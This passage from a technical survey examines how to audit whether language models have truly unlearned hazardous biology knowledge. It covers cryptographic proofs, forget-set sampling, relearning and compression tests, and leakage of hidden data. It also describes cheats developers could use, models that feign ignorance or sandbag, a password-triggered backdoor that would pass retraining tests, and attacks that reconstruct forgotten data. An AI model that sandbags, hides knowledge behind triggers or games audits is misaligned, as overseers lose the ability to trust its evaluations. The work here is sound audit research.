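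Wang and colleagues therefore use a verifiable random function to choose the batches. The company can't predict or steer the output of this cryptographic tool, and anyone can check that the company used it correctly. The tool doesn't help when the remaining data contains a near-copy of the forbidden record, because a batch with the near-copy has almost the same effect as one with the record itself. So they also require the company to prove how similar the updates from its chosen records are to those from the removed record, and they flag records whose updates are too similar. *ZK-APEX* has a simpler defence because its update involves no random choices that a company could exploit.

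Near-copies are rare in customer records but common in a scientific field, where ten laboratories may describe the same technique. Flagging them all would amount to compiling a new forget set.

An update like RMU gives the developer other choices to exploit. If the developer set α, the weight on preserving other abilities, far too high, it could run the update, prove every step and still end up with nearly the original model. The agreed statement therefore has to include every setting, and the random seed should come from a source the developer doesn't control. The auditor should also read the retain set, which is harmless, to make sure it doesn't reteach the hazardous material, and check that the proof uses the same set.

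Luck and colleagues show how proofs of a test score can fail when the prover knows the test in advance. In their example, an insurance company must prove its model is accurate but wants to deny most claims. The company trains a decision tree on the audit cases with the right answers, and surrounds each with almost identical cases marked "deny". The tree learns to answer the audit cases correctly and to deny nearly everything else. In their experiments, a model could pass an audit that required 99% accuracy yet score only about 30% on new cases from the same source. The proof of accuracy is valid, and so would be a proof that the company trained the tree correctly. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data don't catch the attack, because the company can add extra copies of the audit cases until the two look alike. Of nine published certification schemes they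 examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, some because they allow public test data.

A developer that wants to appear to have removed knowledge would train the model to fail the audit questions. If it knew the forget set before committing to the original model, it might also be able to adjust that model so that the agreed update removed little of the knowledge. Nobody appears to have tried this, but having the developer commit to the original model before it learns the forget set prevents it and takes no extra work.

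The defence that Luck and colleagues propose is to have the developer commit to the model first. The auditor then draws fresh test cases, and the developer proves its score on those. With *n* cases and a margin δ, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, the chance that the guarantee fails is below one in a thousand. An auditor with 900 questions would need a margin of about 0.065 for the same confidence. The guarantee allows for twice the margin, so a model that met a 30% limit on hazardous questions might have a true score of up to 43%. The developer sees the questions during the proof, so the auditor needs new ones for each proof.

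A proof also covers only the models identified in its commitments. The developer could commit to an old model that no customer ever used, or keep the original and continue serving it. Maheri and colleagues require every later answer and update to refer to the unlearned model's commitment, rather than trying to prove that the old weights are gone. Proving each answer of a large model is impractical at 15 minutes a pass, so an enclave that checks the hash of the weights it loads seems a better way to enforce this requirement.

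Some developers may offer something cheaper than a proof. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, have the provider measure how much less likely the unlearned model finds a text than the original model did. For a response with $|A|$ tokens, the average gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

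where each probability takes account of the question and the earlier tokens. A large gap on the forget set and a small one elsewhere count as evidence of deletion. When a method leaves no clear gap, they train the model further to produce one. The provider thus computes the evidence and can also manufacture it. In their full system, moreover, the original model still drafts the answers, and the provider discards any that show a large gap. That may satisfy someone who wants her name kept out of the answers, but a developer could present the same statistic while the hazardous knowledge sat intact on its servers.

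### Whether the committed set is the right one

Even if none of this happens, a valid proof, like an enclave's signature, doesn't show that the forget set is adequate. The root could commit to 24,500 documents that have nothing to do with hazardous knowledge.

In a privacy case, the person who asks for deletion can hash her own record and check that it is on the list of deleted records, but with hazardous data only the custodian can do this. An independent custodian should therefore build the hash tree, sign the root and publish the signature. The auditor can then quickly compare the signed root with the one in the developer's proof, without access to the data. If they match, the developer can't have used a milder data set.

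Luck and colleagues suggest a similar use of signatures against a different attack, in which a company weakens a privacy guarantee by putting several copies of a person's record into the training data. If each person signed her own record, the company could prove that every record had a valid signature from a different person. They haven't built such a scheme and expect it would be hard to make efficient. A single signature on the root is much easier to handle, because the root is public and the signature can be checked outside the proof.

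The signature shows where the set came from but not whether it was well chosen. A careless custodian can sign a poor selection, and if the developer is its own custodian, the signature adds almost no assurance. Someone other than the custodian therefore has to examine the documents.

### Opening documents at random

A cleared expert can sample the forget set much as an auditor can sample a hidden test. The auditor picks documents at random and the custodian opens them to the expert, who checks each against the root and judges whether it belongs in a forget set on the agreed subject. If a share *p* of the documents is irrelevant, the chance that *n* openings include at least one of these is

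$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If the expert opens 59 documents and finds nothing irrelevant, she can therefore be fairly confident that less than 5% of the set is filler. The table gives the number of openings for other cases:

| Share of irrelevant documents | Openings for a 95% chance of finding one | Openings for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
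| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The number of documents that must be sampled hardly depends on the size of the set. Fifty-nine documents are about 0.25% of the WMDP biology corpus, and an expert could probably read them in a week or two. The developer benefits as well, because it cannot otherwise learn whether the custodian has padded the set with ordinary biology that the developer's customers need.

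The custodian must not be able to predict the sample, or it could put the filler where nobody will look. The random numbers therefore have to be drawn after the custodian commits to the root, for example from a public lottery on a date fixed in advance. If they were computed from the root itself, the custodian could keep changing a random string, which changes the root and the sample, until the sample contained no filler. With 5% filler, about one sample in twenty contains none, so this would take only about twenty attempts.

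### Finding what the custodian left out

Omissions are probably a bigger danger than filler. A forget set with 5% irrelevant papers may work nearly as well as one without them, but if the set has nothing on making a virus more transmissible, the model may or may not unlearn that subject. As with a hidden test, opening documents at random can't reveal the omission, because the expert sees only documents that are in the set.

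She needs something to compare the set with, such as a list of topics with a minimum share of the documents for each. Independent experts could write the list from a threat model before anyone opens a document. If the list requires at least 5% of the documents to deal with reverse genetics, and none of 59 opened documents does, then either the custodian has not met that minimum or a result with a probability below 5% has occurred.

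The custodian can make this check more precise by building a separate hash tree for each topic. A missing topic is then obvious because it has no root. The expert can also test each topic separately for filler, but with twelve topics and 59 openings in each, she would have to read 708 documents. If the list of topics is too sensitive to publish, only the custodian, the auditor and the expert need to see it.

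A topic list can't show how detailed the documents are. The custodian could fill the section on reverse genetics with textbook chapters and leave out the laboratory protocols, and every document would still be on topic. To test for this, the expert can list 50 documents that she thinks any serious forget set on the subject should contain, without telling the custodian beforehand, and ask it to open each one that is in the tree. If it can open 40, the set covers about 80% of what she had in mind, with a margin of about 11 percentage points. For each document it can't open, the custodian may be able to show her another with the same content. That should count, since the aim is to cover the knowledge rather than particular papers.

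Nobody appears to have tried this on a real forget set. It reveals little about the other documents and is the only one of these checks that measures omissions within a topic. But the expert can name only documents she knows. If the custodian is a government laboratory with unpublished results, an outside expert won't know what to ask for, and the people who do know probably work for the custodian.

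## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed

Even if a custodian supplies a complete forget set and a developer proves that it ran the agreed update on every document, the knowledge might still be in the weights. The usual evidence of removal is a low score on questions about the subject, but a model may fail a question either because the weights no longer contain the answer or because the answer is suppressed. If it is only suppressed, someone who can train or alter the model further may be able to recover it.

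### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Call the correct answer *Y*, the trained weights θ and the unlearning method *U*. The method has removed the fact completely if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

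Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The organisation began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949 and the training texts had given that date, the weights after unlearning would have to look the same, apart from random variation between training runs. Even someone who could read the weights perfectly would then learn nothing about the date.

No test can establish that the knowledge is gone, because it would have to rule out every way of extracting it, and a tester can only try some. A successful extraction shows that the knowledge was still there, provided that the test did not itself supply it. If every attempt fails, the strength of the evidence that the knowledge is gone depends on how much effort went into extracting it.

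### Asking the model again

The easiest test is to challenge the model's first answer. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, did this with the WMDP biology questions. In one version, they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right. In another, they told the model when it was wrong and removed the option it had chosen. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B. Gradient ascent trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget set, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable variant.

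| Version of the model | First answer | Asked to reconsider | Wrong option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 75.7 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 70.2 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 53.8 |

Removing a wrong option makes guessing easier. A model that guesses at random gets 25% right on the first try and a third of the remaining 75% on the second, for a total of 50%. Gradient ascent's 75.7% is about 26 points above chance. Asking the model to reconsider gives no hint about the answer, so the rise from 25.0% to 41.5% is clearer evidence that knowledge remained.

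The RMU model's results hardly changed, but Pan and Wang suspect that this was because the model had become rigid. When told it was wrong, the original model changed its answer almost every time, while the RMU model did so in only 17.6% of cases. The RMU model's score on the general exam MMLU also fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after a conversation that included WMDP questions, but did not fall similarly after one about sociology. Hazardous text anywhere in the conversation seems to disable the model, which would make its wrong answers weak evidence of what its weights contain.

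The other two methods had damaged the model before any conversation took place. Gradient ascent had lowered its MMLU score from 57.4% to 24.8%, and NPO had lowered it to 27.7%. These results show that a low first score can be superficial, but they are weaker evidence about a method that leaves the rest of the model intact.

### Compressing the weights

Companies often compress a model before release by rounding each weight to one of a few values. This can partly undo unlearning. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied a common format with 16 possible values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084. They estimate that an update spread over all 8 billion weights can't change each one by more than about 0.000002 without harming the model's other abilities. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before the unlearning.

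Gradient ascent cut the model's WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression raised it to 31.0%. Across six existing methods and two models, compression raised the biology score in five cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in four. The largest rise on any subject was 13 points, for cybersecurity on Qwen 3 8B. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues that reported recovery of up to 83%.

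Rounding can only be part of the explanation. If it had erased every change, the compressed model would have been identical to a compressed original and scored near 76%. About one weight in 380 probably lies close enough to a rounding boundary to round differently. Those weights then move by a full step, which would preserve part of the unlearning.

Even so, this test is attractive to an auditor because it doesn't require the forget set. Rounding also can't add knowledge of virology to a model, so a clear rise must come from knowledge that was already there. A rise of two or three points may be noise.

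Sadhu and colleagues also propose a newer method, MANSU, which locates the layers that contribute most to the hazardous answers, changes only those layers, and enlarges each small change until it survives rounding. Llama's biology score fell to 43.0%, then to 39.0% after compression, while its MMLU score dropped only from 60.3% to 57.3%. Qwen's biology score fell from 80.3% to 61.7%, then to 58.1% after compression. Allowing for guesses, the compressed Llama could still answer about 19% of the questions and the compressed Qwen about 44%. MANSU makes unlearning more durable but falls far short of removing the knowledge. Its four design goals do not include resistance to further training.

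### Looking inside the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier used to predict the right answer from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the computation, but the knowledge may still be in the weights even if it fails. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models, although other researchers have extracted answers from the same kind of model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a safeguard. A probe measures only what the model computed on a given run, and RMU scrambles the input to the later layers while leaving their weights unchanged.

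Sadhu and colleagues compare the computation before and after unlearning. An attribution method estimates how much each connection *e* in the relevant part of the model contributes to the right answer, giving a score $s_e$ for the original model and $s'_e$ for the unlearned one. Their measure is the relative change:

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e - s'_e|}{\sum_e |s_e|}$$

A value near zero means the same connections still serve the same function. LUNAR, a method that redirects activations, scored between 0.03 and 0.05, which suggests it left the knowledge in place.

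A high value is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed, though a value near zero is a useful warning. MANSU reached 1.14 on biology, but it chooses which layers to change using the same attribution method as the measure, so the measure is biased towards it. A simplified version of NPO reached 1.43 while its MMLU score fell to 29.5%, so much of that change was general damage.

### Relearning from harmless text

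If unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, a little further training may be enough to undo it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with public text. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, then trained the model on general background paragraphs related to 15 WMDP questions, after checking the paragraphs for direct answers. They tested the model on 70 questions without the answer options, and a language model graded its written answers from 1 to 10.

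The original model averaged 5.9. Unlearning lowered this to between 1.1 and 2.2, depending on the method, and the background text raised it again to between 5.0 and 6.2. On Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 3.7 to between 1.0 and 2.6, then rose to between 3.0 and 4.0.

Another model graded the answers on how relevant and useful they looked, so a confident wrong answer might have earned a good grade. Three of the five relearned versions of Zephyr scored slightly higher than the original, which recovery alone can't explain. Relearning restored the RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences properly.

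Researchers used a toy experiment to show how retraining on related text can bring back unlearned knowledge. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, made it unlearn the lists, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" again every time after 17 training steps if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without breaking the link between them. In a related trial, even gibberish brought the pair back 9% of the time.

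Further training on unrelated text gives a cleaner test, because little of the knowledge that returns can be newly learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers. The models with circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, soon regained their WMDP knowledge. The filtered models, which had been trained on very little of the hazardous material, did not improve. An auditor can run this test without the custodian. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because knowledge that stays suppressed after training on Wikipedia may still return after training on text about viruses.

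### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a stronger test that uses facts from the forget set itself. They collected facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They first made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, then retrained it on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. The retraining should make the model try to answer this kind of question again, but it doesn't include the answers to the held-out questions.

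They tested RMU, a combination of gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on random wrong answers. They did the same retraining on the original model and calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. This overstates the recovery somewhat, because correct guesses count in both scores. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores leaves 32 points out of 40, or 80%.

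By contrast, when Deeb and Roger taught the model invented names and birth years in a separate round of training shortly before the unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts because they know the model had no other source for them, but such tests may make a method look more thorough than it is.

These results are from 2024 and apply to the methods of that time. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, wrote that those techniques were much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information. The test remains more useful than the figures because it can be run on any new method.

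The retraining test can still miss suppressed knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. Deeb and Roger tried to produce this failure by making a model hide some birth years while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, but they caution that a more natural case might turn out differently. The test also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as planning an experiment is hard to divide into independent parts.

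### A split that only the custodian sees

An auditor can run this test on WMDP, but a version with the hidden facts has to take place where she can't see them. The custodian could run it in a secure enclave:

1. The developer commits to the unlearned weights. The custodian turns the forget set into short questions, removes those that overlap and commits to the list.
2. A public random number divides the questions into five groups, so neither side can choose an easy split.
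3. The agreed program retrains a copy of the model on four groups and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this with a fresh copy for each group, so that every question is held out once.
4. The program does the same with the original model and with a control model that never had the knowledge.
5. It reports three held-out scores and deletes the retrained copies, which have just been trained on hazardous material.

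With $a_u$, $a_o$ and $a_c$ for the scores of the unlearned, original and control models, the share of the knowledge that came back is

$$R = \frac{a_u - a_c}{a_o - a_c}$$

If the scores are 57%, 65% and 31%, *R* is 26/34, or 76%. Subtracting the control's score corrects for guessing and for anything the training questions reveal about the held-out ones. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the invented birth years, it scored at most 31.2%, close enough to the 25% expected from guessing to show that the facts were nearly independent.

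Nobody appears to have run such a test on an undisclosed forget set. The main difficulty would be finding enough independent questions. Deeb and Roger used 785 questions from WMDP after removing overlapping ones, and testing on all of them gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Independent questions are harder to find for a laboratory protocol than for the dates of historical events, because the steps of a protocol depend on one another much more. The custodian could hold out whole topics instead of single questions, but retraining on one topic might then fail to undo the suppression of another.

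### Recovering knowledge that was never there

An auditor could just as well make the opposite error and accuse a developer whose model has lost the knowledge. A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft token is a list of this kind that doesn't have to match any word, so a tester with access to the model's weights can adjust it until the model produces a chosen text. Some researchers have treated success in producing the text as proof that unlearning failed.

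Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show that eliciting an answer with soft tokens is not reliable evidence that a model still knows it. They used questions about invented authors and counted the soft tokens needed to get the expected answer from Llama 2. A model that had never seen the authors needed 3.07 on average, one trained on them needed 2.95, and seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single soft token could also make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400.

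The tester must supply the target text to adjust the tokens, so the answer comes from her. Adjusting them on some questions and testing on others avoids this. O'Brien and colleagues similarly attacked the filtered models' activations, using 32 questions that were not in the test. The attack still raised the models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores in the cloze format, which shows no options. The researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

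Further training can mislead an auditor in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false versions of the forget papers, expecting this to suppress the knowledge, but the models' WMDP scores often went up. The researchers guess that the biology-themed text helped the models exploit clues in the questions. An auditor who saw only the higher scores might well conclude that she had recovered hidden knowledge.

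A reader of Roger's post objected that even if all knowledge of Harry Potter could be cut out of a model, the cut might leave a gap that let a few related texts quickly restore the rest. Roger replied that such a gap would give him little confidence, because an attacker could fill it too. He is right where attackers can train the model. But if the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune, an easily filled gap is much less dangerous than an answer that a clever prompt can extract.

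### The filtered baseline

To tell whether a model is recovering suppressed knowledge or learning it anew, the auditor needs to know how fast a model without that knowledge would learn from the same text. A baseline model trained on filtered data provides this comparison, and the best public example is the set of models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch.

Deep Ignorance used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set and build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Its strong filter dropped every training document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, a weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Even when the classifier checked flagged documents in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.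 On WMDP biology questions in cloze format, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the forget papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with existing safeguards added after training, as expected if the filtered models had to learn the material from scratch while the others only had to recover it.

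The following example compares relearning curves, with invented scores that start near the real cloze results. All four models train on the same related text, and the numbers are percentages:

| Training steps | Original | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B | Filtered baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| 100 | 37 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 39 | 33 | 32 |

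Before the training, A and B are indistinguishable. After 100 steps, A has gained eight points and the baseline has gained one. With the 1,076 cloze questions, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about four points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A can't have learned much from the text in 100 steps, since the baseline learned almost nothing from it. By the formula for *R*, A has recovered (33 − 25)/(37 − 25), or about two thirds, of the knowledge. B stays within a point of the baseline throughout, so this test gives no sign that B has suppressed knowledge.

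The early steps are the most informative. By step 10,000, the baseline has gained eight points by learning from the text. An auditor who tested B only then, without a baseline, would see its score rise from 25% to 33% and might wrongly fail it.

The comparison works only if the baseline resembles the audited model in everything but the filtered data. For a frontier model, this would require a second full training run, which few developers would pay for. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored about 50% on WMDP when training stopped, well below other models of similar size. A developer could train a smaller pair of models, one filtered and one unlearned, but the result would be evidence about the unlearning method rather than the audited model. O'Brien and colleagues cite a possible shortcut by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained small models to imitate a larger one on filtered data. Lee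 and colleagues tested this only on models of up to 500 million parameters and with attacks of up to 500 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the forget set. If that set is undisclosed, its custodian would have to run the filter over the developer's training data or give the developer a list of terms that would itself describe the hazardous subject.

### Refusals and feigned ignorance

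A model that declines to answer hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. One of the seven unlearning methods that Chen and colleagues tested trains the model to refuse, and it would look successful on a test that counts every missing answer as forgetting. The auditor should ask for a separate count of refusals and, where possible, read the probability that the model assigns to each candidate answer instead of the written reply.

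Feigned ignorance is harder to spot because the model gives a wrong answer. Training on random wrong answers, one of the methods Deeb and Roger tried, comes close to teaching a model to do this. Sometimes the score alone is enough to detect feigned ignorance. A model that guesses on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions should get 25%, give or take 2.4 points. A score of 18% would mean that the model was avoiding the right answers, which it can do only if it retains some information about which answers are right.

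A score of exactly 25% is also less reassuring than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 34% to 37% even on the 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options alone, so a capable model that scores 25% isn't behaving like one that never learned the subject.

A model could in principle sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without its developer's knowledge. Roger argues that the split test should be fairly robust to this. Retraining rewards correct answers on four groups of questions, and the fifth comes from the same pool, so a model that knows the answers should start giving them there too. A commenter on his post argues that if someone found a way to make suppression resist fine-tuning, a developer could train a model to answer only when the prompt contained a password. The model would then pass the split test, but anyone with the password could still get the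 answers. The commenter thinks such resistance is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and the evidence so far supports this. Deeb and Roger broke one method designed to resist fine-tuning by searching more widely for training settings that worked.

### The access that each test requires

All of these tests need questions about the subject, which can be public stand-ins or the custodian's own. They differ in what the auditor must be able to do with the model, and in whether anyone has to use the forget set:

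| Test | Access to the model | Forget set needed | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questioning | Answers | No | Mistakes rigidity for removal |
| Cloze questions | Probabilities | No | Misses suppressed knowledge |
| Compression | Weights, or a compressed copy | No | Takes noise for recovery |
| Linear probe | Activations | No | Misses knowledge the model doesn't use |
| Comparison of connections | Weights before and after unlearning | No | Mistakes damage for removal |
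| Training on unrelated text | Fine-tuning | No | Misses well-suppressed knowledge |
| Training on related public text | Fine-tuning | No | Mistakes learning for recovery |
| Retraining on a hidden split | Fine-tuning of three models | Yes | Misses facts hidden separately |
| Soft tokens | Weights | Yes, for the exact answers | Elicits text the model never learned |
| Filtered baseline | The training data and a second training run | Yes, to build the filter | Compares unlike models |

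Fine-tuning doesn't always require access to the weights. Hu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, and an auditor could use the same service. If a developer will grant only one kind of access beyond ordinary questions, the auditor should ask for this one. She can first fine-tune on unrelated text, which requires only the developer's permission, and then on the hidden split if the custodian agrees.

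## What an audit can reveal about the hidden data

An auditor who compares a model before and after unlearning, or asks the custodian for a score on each topic, may learn something about the forget set as well as the model. The developer, who often sees the auditor's questions, and anyone who reads the report may learn about the forget set too. The custodian still has to release something, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to believe the result.

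### Five channels

Suppose the forget set is a restaurant's secret cookbook. A developer claims that its model has unlearned the recipes, and an auditor checks the claim.

Audit questions can reveal hidden data, whatever the model answers. For example, anyone who reads the question "How long should I smoke the butter for the shortbread?" learns that the shortbread contains smoked butter.

If the unlearning failed, the model's answers contain the hazardous information in the forget set. If it worked crudely, the model may discuss other topics normally but produce gibberish about the removed ones, and an outsider can then work out what the forget set covers.

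**Scores by topic.** Suppose the forget set is a cookbook. If an audit report lists 40 questions on pastry, five on soup and none on bread, those counts alone indicate what the book covers. A fall in score from 80% to 20% on pastry, with no change on soup, shows more exactly what the developer removed.

A developer can infer what is on a hidden test by repeatedly changing the model and resubmitting it, even if the custodian returns only the number of correct answers. For example, the developer can teach the model that the shortbread contains smoked butter. If the score then rises by one, the test probably has a question about that. The developer can also teach many facts at once. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate facts is on the test, the developer can teach the model half of them, see whether the score rises, and keep halving the list. Ten submissions are enough if the scores contain no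 random variation.

**Access to both versions.** Take a "model" that stores only the average amount of sugar in the restaurant's five cakes, which is 150 grams. After the developer removes one recipe, the average is 148 grams. The missing cake must contain

$$5 \times 150 - 4 \times 148 = 158 \text{ grams}$$

Neither average gives this away alone.

The same kind of comparison works on simple machine-learning models. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) studied a classifier that labels each new item by copying the label of the most similar stored example. Querying it before and after a deletion was enough to recover the deleted example completely. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstruction of records deleted from linear regression models.

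Some attacks try to identify a whole forgotten category instead of a single record, which is closer to finding the subject of a hidden forget set. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tries to reconstruct typical features of each class from an unlearned classifier. If a class's features can't be reconstructed, the developer probably removed that class.

### What researchers have recovered from language models

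Someone without access to the forget set can often tell that a language model has undergone unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) applied RMU and NPO to four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using WMDP, then trained a small classifier to distinguish each unlearned model from its original.

The classifier detected NPO almost perfectly from the models' written answers alone. RMU was harder to detect this way. From answers to general exam questions, the classifier was right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B, little better than chance, but 96% of the time for Yi-34B. Given the models' final activations, it was nearly always right, even on subjects unrelated to the forget set. The classifier had to distinguish each unlearned model only from its own original, which is probably easier than distinguishing unlearning from fine-tuning for some other purpose.

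A developer that announces it has removed bioweapons knowledge has already disclosed that it used unlearning. The custodian has more reason to worry about a follow-up experiment that tried to identify whether a given prompt belonged to the forgotten subject. It was more than 70% accurate on an even mix of relevant and irrelevant prompts. A good enough version of this test could reconstruct the restricted list of papers in the WMDP biology forget set.

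A test that is right 70% of the time, both for papers in the forget set and for papers outside it, would not help an attacker much. If the attacker ran it on a million biology papers, 24,500 of them in the forget set, it would flag about 17,000 of those and 293,000 others. Only 5.5% of the flagged papers would belong to the set, compared with 2.5% of the original million, and the attacker would still have to read over 300,000 papers. Telling virology papers in the set from those outside it is probably also harder than telling WMDP questions from general ones.

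Access to the weights makes the hidden data much easier to identify. In *FUMA*, a Stanford course project, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made versions of Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question each, then tried to identify that question among five candidates. The best attack that used only outputs succeeded about 23% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The best attack that used the weights succeeded 99% of the time, and still picked the right question 90% of the time when there were 2,878 candidates.

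These conditions favoured the attacker. The unlearning procedure repeated one question 600 times, and the best attack measured the small added LoRA matrices separately from the rest of the model. A simpler attack that did not separate them succeeded only 35% to 41% of the time. However, a larger forget set would not necessarily hide its contents, since the attack became more confident when the model had unlearned 20 questions on a topic instead of one.

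Neither of these attacks recovers hidden text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, did so by comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the forget set and one retrained without it. They gave the attacker the first half of each sentence, or the question in the case of the invented authors, and counted how often it produced the rest exactly. The figures are percentages:

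| Forgotten text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| General biology | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| General biology | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The new version alone leaked almost nothing. On Llama 2, most of the leakage came from the old version, and having both versions added 2.5 to 5.4 points. The biology text came from WMDP's harmless retain corpus, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hazardous text an attacker could recover. Wu and colleagues had also trained the models on the text two or three times shortly beforehand, which makes exact recall more likely.

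This was retraining, but developers of large models mostly use approximate methods such as RMU. These methods compute the weight change directly from the forget set, so the change may carry information about the set even if the model was never trained on it. *UnlearnShield* (2026) describes attacks that search for an input whose removal would produce the same change, and *TRACE* (2026) examines text reconstruction after approximate unlearning of language models. A single image that caused the whole change is presumably much easier to recover than one of 24,500 papers whose effects are mixed together.

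### When the evidence is also the leak

Tiwary and colleagues use the gap between the old and new models' probabilities as evidence of deletion. They point out that anything that separates forgotten from retained data can also help an outsider work out which is which. They tested eleven unlearning methods on data about invented authors, and none managed to give good evidence of deletion, avoid this leakage, forget the right material and keep the rest all at once. RMU gave clear evidence but leaked. NPO and two other methods gave good evidence and avoided leakage but damaged the model's other knowledge.

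Those three methods suggest that an audit can sometimes produce evidence of unlearning without leaking information about the forget set. The provider compares the old model with the new one, but an outsider sees only the new one and may not be able to detect a difference that is obvious to the provider.

In June 2026, Tang, Joshi and Kundu proved in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that, for one class of models, an auditor who questions the model can't avoid the trade-off. Their auditor is honest but curious, meaning she follows the rules but tries to learn more from the answers than the audit requires.

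### The compliance game and the curiosity game

Let the training data contain *n* records, which divide into the forget set $D_u$ and the retained data $D_r$. The original weights are θ, and full unlearning would change them by Δ. A developer that wants to cheat applies only a share η of that change:

$$\theta_u = \theta + \eta\,\Delta, \qquad 0 \le \eta < 1$$

At η = 0 the developer does nothing, and η = 1 would be honest unlearning.

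In the compliance game, the developer either completes the unlearning or carries out only a share η of it. The auditor sends *T* questions and receives the model's probabilities, each with random noise of standard deviation σ. She decides from this transcript whether the unlearning was complete. She accepts partial unlearning with probability at most α and rejects full unlearning with probability at most α′.

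In the curiosity game, she uses the same transcript to guess whether a particular record $z^*$ is in the retained data. Her advantage measures how much the transcript improves her guess, from 0 for no help to 1 for certainty, and β is the upper limit on that advantage. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, an advantage of β means she guesses right with probability (1 + β)/2.

The theorem links the two games:

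$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1 - \alpha - \alpha') - o(1)$$

The term *o*(1) stands for leftovers that vanish as *n* grows with *T* and σ fixed. The factor κ describes how closely the two games are connected:

$$\kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

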